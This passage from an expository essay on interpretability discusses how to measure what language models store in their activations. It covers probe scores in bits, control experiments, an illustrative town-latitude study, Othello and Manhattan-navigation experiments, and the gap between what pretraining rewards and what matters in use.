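To measure the probe's success in bits, sort the answers into classes and have the probe give each class a probability. If B is the right class and q is the probability the probe gives it,

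decoded information = H(B) − E[−log₂ q].

With 16 equally common classes, H(B) is 4 bits, so a probe with an average loss of 2.5 bits has decoded 1.5 bits. This is usable information as Xu and colleagues define it, with linear probes as the allowed models. (It is in bits per fact and the score is in bits per token, so the test concerns how one changes with the other.)

For the shuffled-label control, the researcher gives each town the latitude of another town and retrains the probe. With 4,096 activations per town, a linear probe can usually fit any labels for 2,000 towns, so a good fit on the training towns is not evidence that the activations encode latitude. On held-out towns, the probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does better, some towns are probably in both sets, perhaps under two spellings.

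An untrained network shows how much a probe can extract from the input when the model has learned nothing. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum summary of an early Othello study, describes how the study trained a network to predict moves and then probed it for the contents of each square. A linear probe got about 25% of squares wrong, barely better than with an untrained, randomly initialised network. A two-layer probe cut the error to about 5% for the network trained on synthetic games but did not help with the untrained one, so the information came from training.

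The linear probe's failure depended on the labels. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* notes that later work using standard probes got different results when the labels depended on whose turn it was. A researcher who finds nothing should therefore try other ways of expressing the answer before concluding that the model lacks it.

Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before it processes their context. A probe that receives only these embeddings controls for clues in the name itself. For example, many place names in Brittany begin with "Plou", so a probe could learn to put any such town in the north-west of France. Shuffling the labels would not expose this, because it also destroys the link between "Plou" and Brittany. The embedding-only probe can still use that link, so any information beyond what it finds must come from the rest of the network.

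### Latitudes of large and small towns

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a researcher takes 2,000 towns from ten countries and divides each country into 16 latitude bands with equally many towns. A town's band therefore has an entropy of 4 bits, even when the country is known. The corpus has 10¹³ tokens. Texts seldom state a latitude, but knowing a town's band saves an average of 0.5 bits in each document that mentions the town, mostly in predicting the names of nearby towns and rivers. A town mentioned in a million documents has a score of 5 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token, and one mentioned in 100 documents has a score of 5 × 10⁻¹².

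A real study would have to measure the saving separately for large and small towns, because an article about a village may well give its coordinates, while most news reports that mention Lyon don't give Lyon's.

Large towns can also be easier to probe for reasons unrelated to their scores. Their names are more often a single token, and a small town is more likely to share its name with a better-known place. The researcher therefore matches towns by name length and leaves out those with ambiguous names. The probe also trains on the same number of towns of each size, because a probe trained mainly on cities might work badly on villages.

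For comparison, the researcher probes for the founding years of companies, sorted into 16 periods and matched to the towns by score. Each entry below is an average over 400 towns or companies, in bits:

| Documents per town | Score, bits per token | Embeddings and activations | Embeddings alone | Added by activations | Added for founding years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
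| 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The activations add nearly the same amount of information about the two kinds of fact in every row except the last, where they add 0.5 bits about latitudes and only 0.1 about founding years. If the added information varies between single facts with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the standard error of this difference is about 0.11 bits, so the 0.4-bit difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If latitudes were simply easier for a linear probe to read than founding years, the activations should have added more about latitudes in the other rows too.

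Without the comparison, the researcher could only fit a curve to the latitudes themselves. A fitted curve runs through the middle of the data, so some towns always lie above it.

### What else can produce an excess

The model may have inferred the small towns' latitudes from other facts. Texts about a village often name its region, and a model that has the region can place the village within a few bands without storing its latitude. To check, the researcher also gives both probes the region. If the information from the controls in the last row then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 bits while the total stays at 0.9, the activations add only 0.1 bits, the same as for founding years. Less obvious inferences are also possible. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* cites two studies in which language models inferred facts from information scattered across their training text.

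The excess can also be a by-product of computations that reduce loss elsewhere. Rofin and colleagues describe how positions in a text share circuits, and subjects could share them too. If the network has learned to derive a location from the names that surround "Lyon", it may do the same for a village, where the result saves almost no loss. Suppressing the computation for villages might take extra capacity. A researcher could test this explanation by training another model on a corpus without the large towns and checking whether the villages' latitudes are still readable.

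The model may also compute a feature early because it helps predict a later token. The relevance score includes savings on later tokens, so early computation creates a false excess only if the researcher's estimate misses those savings. A count-based estimate can miss them, particularly when the later text never mentions latitude.

Rofin and colleagues test for such delayed effects in a trained model by removing a feature from the activations at one position and measuring how far the model's predictions shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They divide the total shift on later tokens by the shift on the next one. A feature with a high ratio mainly serves later predictions. In Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, features with unusually high or low ratios were often related to programming or the formal structure of text.

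The features they set aside may be more interesting here. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder had extracted 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma. They excluded 1,819 whose removal hardly changed the predictions over a short stretch of following text. A feature that carries information about the world but changes no prediction would be a good candidate for a detached representation. But these 1,819 might affect predictions further on in the text, or they might be products of the autoencoder rather than of Gemma.

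Finally, some of the answer may come from the probe itself. A flexible probe trained on thousands of towns might learn some geography from its training labels and combine it with weak clues in the activations. Using a linear probe, as the protocol does, limits this, and the controls detect part of it. Training the probe on smaller and smaller sets of towns is another check, because a probe that has to learn the geography itself should lose accuracy faster than one that reads a position already present in the activations.

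### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues traced how a network comes to represent information that does not help with the next token. They split the training gradient, which determines how each parameter changes, into three parts. The split applies to one activation, meaning the output of one layer at one position i in the text:

- The direct part passes through this activation to the loss on the next token.
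- The pre-cached part passes through it to the losses on later tokens.
- The shared part does not pass through it at all, but still changes parameters that help compute it.

To separate the parts, they calculate the gradient of each loss twice, once normally and once with the path through the activation blocked. With L_j for the loss on the prediction made at position j, and a superscript b for the blocked version,

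direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_iᵇ,
pre-cached = Σ_{j≠i} (∇L_j − ∇L_jᵇ),
shared = Σ_j ∇L_jᵇ.

The three parts add up to the full gradient because the blocked terms cancel. The direct part should not consistently strengthen a feature that doesn't help predict the next token, but the other two parts still can.

To measure this, the researchers trained a network and fitted linear probes to its final activations, with each probe defining a feature. They repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting parameters and order of data. At every step, they calculated how much each part of the gradient moved the feature's value towards its value in the finished network. The sum over all steps is that part's influence on the feature.

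They applied the method to a six-layer transformer trained on random but legal games of Othello. For a given board, they counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves, and as useless otherwise. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
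| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences are positive, so the network still learns to represent these squares. Judging by the interval midpoints, their combined influence is a little under half that of useful squares, and most of it comes from sharing. The intervals for the two groups' combined influence do not overlap. Probes also decoded useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

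The experiment used a single training run, so the intervals don't measure how much the results vary between runs. To save computation, the researchers measured influence only for the 16 central squares and only at every fourth move. They also describe the results for single squares as noisy.

A disc that does not affect the next move may well affect which moves are legal three turns later, so knowing its colour has a positive relevance score. Finding that the network stores the colours of such discs is therefore not evidence that it stores more than prediction rewards it for storing.

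Othello would suit the graded version of the test. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so a researcher can calculate how much loss a predictor saves by knowing a disc's colour. Suppose a predictor cannot tell the colour of one disc, and both colours are equally likely. Ten moves are legal whichever colour it is, and an eleventh is legal for only one of the colours. Knowing the colour then saves about 0.05 bits on that move. Knowing the colour of a disc that determined most of the legal moves would save far more, although Rofin and colleagues would count both squares as useful. The researcher could add up the savings for each square over the rest of the game and plot these scores against the probe's success.

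### Keeping the whole world or only the goal

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) argue in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* that Othello has another drawback as a test, because the set of legal moves reveals most of the board. A network that kept only what it needed to choose legal moves would look much like one that modelled the whole board whether or not it needed to. They therefore designed a task to distinguish the two.

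In their task, a language model reads a description of containers, the objects in them, and a target arrangement, then writes the steps an agent should take to reach that arrangement. The researchers distinguish three levels of detail in what the model might represent. The fullest includes everything needed to predict how the world changes after any action, such as where every object is. A narrower level keeps only how good each available action is in the long run. The narrowest keeps only the best next action. If two states differ only in the location of a coat that is irrelevant to the target, they differ at the first level but can be identical at the other two.

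They probed several open models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems that Llama 2 13B solved from 3% to 88%. It also raised the probes' scores for goal-related information, such as the agent's location and the direction of the next object, by roughly 40 to 70 points on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Scores for the names of containers and the locations of all objects changed by under 5 points. In a variant where a previously irrelevant detail became necessary for the goal, the fine-tuned model encoded that detail too.

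That variant is the most relevant to the score because it changes the reward for a piece of information without changing the kind of information. A pragmatic account predicts this result, but the models still kept some irrelevant information. Fine-tuned models scored 15 to 20 on container names, and Phi-3 17B, which had no fine-tuning on this task, scored 43.

The score also depends on which activations are probed. The low scores for object locations came from the activations at the last token, from which the model predicts its next step. When Li, Cao and Cheung instead probed the activations at each object's name, the score was about 96, and adding the last activation did not improve it. When they probed for whether an object was near the agent, the activations at the object's name alone scored about 42, and adding the last activation raised this to 92. The full arrangement was thus still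 available in the network, but not at the last token. A study of latitudes should likewise probe several positions and layers before concluding that the model has discarded something.

These experiments concern facts that a model has just read in its prompt, whereas the relevance score was defined for facts about the world that a model learns in pretraining. The experiments support the idea that reward shapes what a network keeps, but they don't measure how strongly it does so for facts learned in pretraining.

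### Accurate probes and incoherent maps

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the model has a coherent picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues showed this with transformers trained on driving directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

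They compared a standard probe for the car's current intersection with two tests of the model's predictions. The first test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The second takes two different situations and the continuations that are valid in only one of them, and measures how many of these the model allows in that situation but not in the other.

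| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Same situation treated alike | Different situations told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three trained models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the probe usually recovered the car's location, but the two models trained on shortest routes scored badly on both tests of coherence. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with random legal ones, these two models completed a valid route in 8% and 3% of cases, while the model trained on random walks always did.

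The differences between the models fit the view that relevance is a matter of degree. Random walks include many turns that shortest routes avoid, so knowing the less useful streets saves more loss there. The training sets also differed in size, but this probably does not explain all the differences. The model trained on routes computed from altered lengths had 14 times as much text as the one trained on shortest routes and far more parameters, but was no more coherent overall.

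Large language models of the time showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved all of a set of three-person seating puzzles, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged the same further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. More recent papers report similar gaps. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested whether transformers trained on Othello treat identical boards alike when learning new tasks from small datasets. They scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for transformers without the Othello training. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) reports that language models fail to track a chess game coherently over long sequences of moves.

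For the latitudes, a probing result should therefore come with a behavioural check, such as asking the model which of two towns lies further north, in several wordings and in both orders. If the probe decodes a village's latitude but the model's answers contradict one another, the model has some information about the village's position but not a usable map. That would be weak evidence for a detached world model, whatever the village's score.

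### Whether a graded score only moves the cut-off

A critic could say that the score doesn't settle the original dispute, because either side can choose a cut-off that supports its view. The binary test required deciding which facts count as relevant, and the score requires deciding how low a fact must score before storing it counts as more than prediction rewards. For example, a readable latitude for a village that scores 5 × 10⁻¹² bits per token is evidence of a detached representation if the cut-off is 10⁻⁹, but ordinary learning if the cut-off is 10⁻¹³.

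The test measures how much the decoded information changes as the score changes, so it does not need a dividing line between rewarded and unrewarded facts. The two hypotheses predict different curves. If storage follows reward, the curve should fall towards zero for facts below the model's threshold frequency. It should also shift as models grow, because larger models have lower thresholds. If the model stores latitudes regardless of reward, the curve should stay fairly flat and move little with model size. Results between these two are also informative. In the invented example, lowering the score by a factor of 10,000 removes 1.3 of the 1.8 bits, so most of the information depends on the score and the remaining 0.5 bits need an explanation.

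This reply works only if the test includes facts that a purely pragmatic system would leave out. A very large model may have room for every town in the sample, so its curve could be flat even if it were purely pragmatic. The researcher then has to find rarer towns or use a smaller model. Related facts, such as the villages' regions, can also flatten the curve, so its shape is informative only if the researcher controls for them.

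The critic is right that no experiment can find a fact that a model learned from text but that prediction does not reward at all. The curve can still show that a model stores one fact better than other facts with the same reward. Calling this excess storage "detached" is an interpretation, but the two sides can at least agree on its size in bits.

Researchers could strengthen the test by changing the scores. They could train two models on the same corpus, but add many varied documents about a random half of the villages to one model's copy. If the latitudes of those villages become much easier to read from that model, their storage depends on exposure. Random assignment also avoids most of the problems with matching. However, the added documents give the model more evidence about the latitudes as well as more reward for storing them, so latitudes that stay unreadable at low counts might be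 missing because the model had too little text to learn them from.

### Frequent in training and important in use

A fact's score is also a poor measure of how much the fact matters to people who use the model, because cross-entropy doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. A dangerous interaction between two rare drugs may appear in a handful of documents, while a celebrity's birthday appears in millions. The birthday then has a far higher score, though a mistake about the drugs could kill someone.

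Dalla Riva states this problem precisely. A model can reach the lowest possible loss on its training text and still predict badly on new tasks. If the training text does not separate two world states, merging them does not increase the training loss, and the simplest optimal encoding merges them. If a new task contains a context where the states differ, the model must still give the same prediction in both, and its loss rises above the lowest possible value by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

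In the earlier example with "yes" and "no", distinguishing the two states saved 0.531 bits in the one context where they differed. If that context never occurs in training, the distinction has a score of zero. If the context makes up a tenth of the predictions in a new task, a model that merged the states has a loss 0.053 bits per token higher on that task. This increase can't be predicted from the model's training loss, which was already as low as possible.

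Dalla Riva reports that experiments with small transformers reproduce this pattern of failure. A model with fixed weights cannot use examples in the prompt to distinguish states that its encoding has merged. Further training on tasks that depend on the distinction can restore it, under assumptions about how developers select and modify models.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests a less idealised case, using planetary orbits. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different, nonsensical law of gravity in each of five samples. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that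 received the true masses, velocities and positions. The transformer may still have had this information, encoded in a form that the further training did not exploit, but learning to predict positions almost perfectly had not prepared it for a closely related task.

The score still measures what pretraining rewards, which is what the probing test needs. Measuring usefulness requires a second score, calculated with the same formula but using the text that the model has to predict in use instead of D. For the rare drug interaction, p_f might be 10⁻¹² in pretraining and 10⁻⁴ in a hospital's queries. If knowing the interaction saves 10 bits each time in both, its score is 100 million times higher in the hospital. The second score still counts only how often the fact comes up and how many bits it saves, so the harm from a wrong answer would need a separate weight.

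To test what next-token prediction rewards, researchers should probe the model as it was at the end of pretraining. Developers usually train the model further on conversations, instructions and tasks that reward other information. If a probe shows that a fact is unexpectedly easy to read from the finished model, this later training may have put it there.
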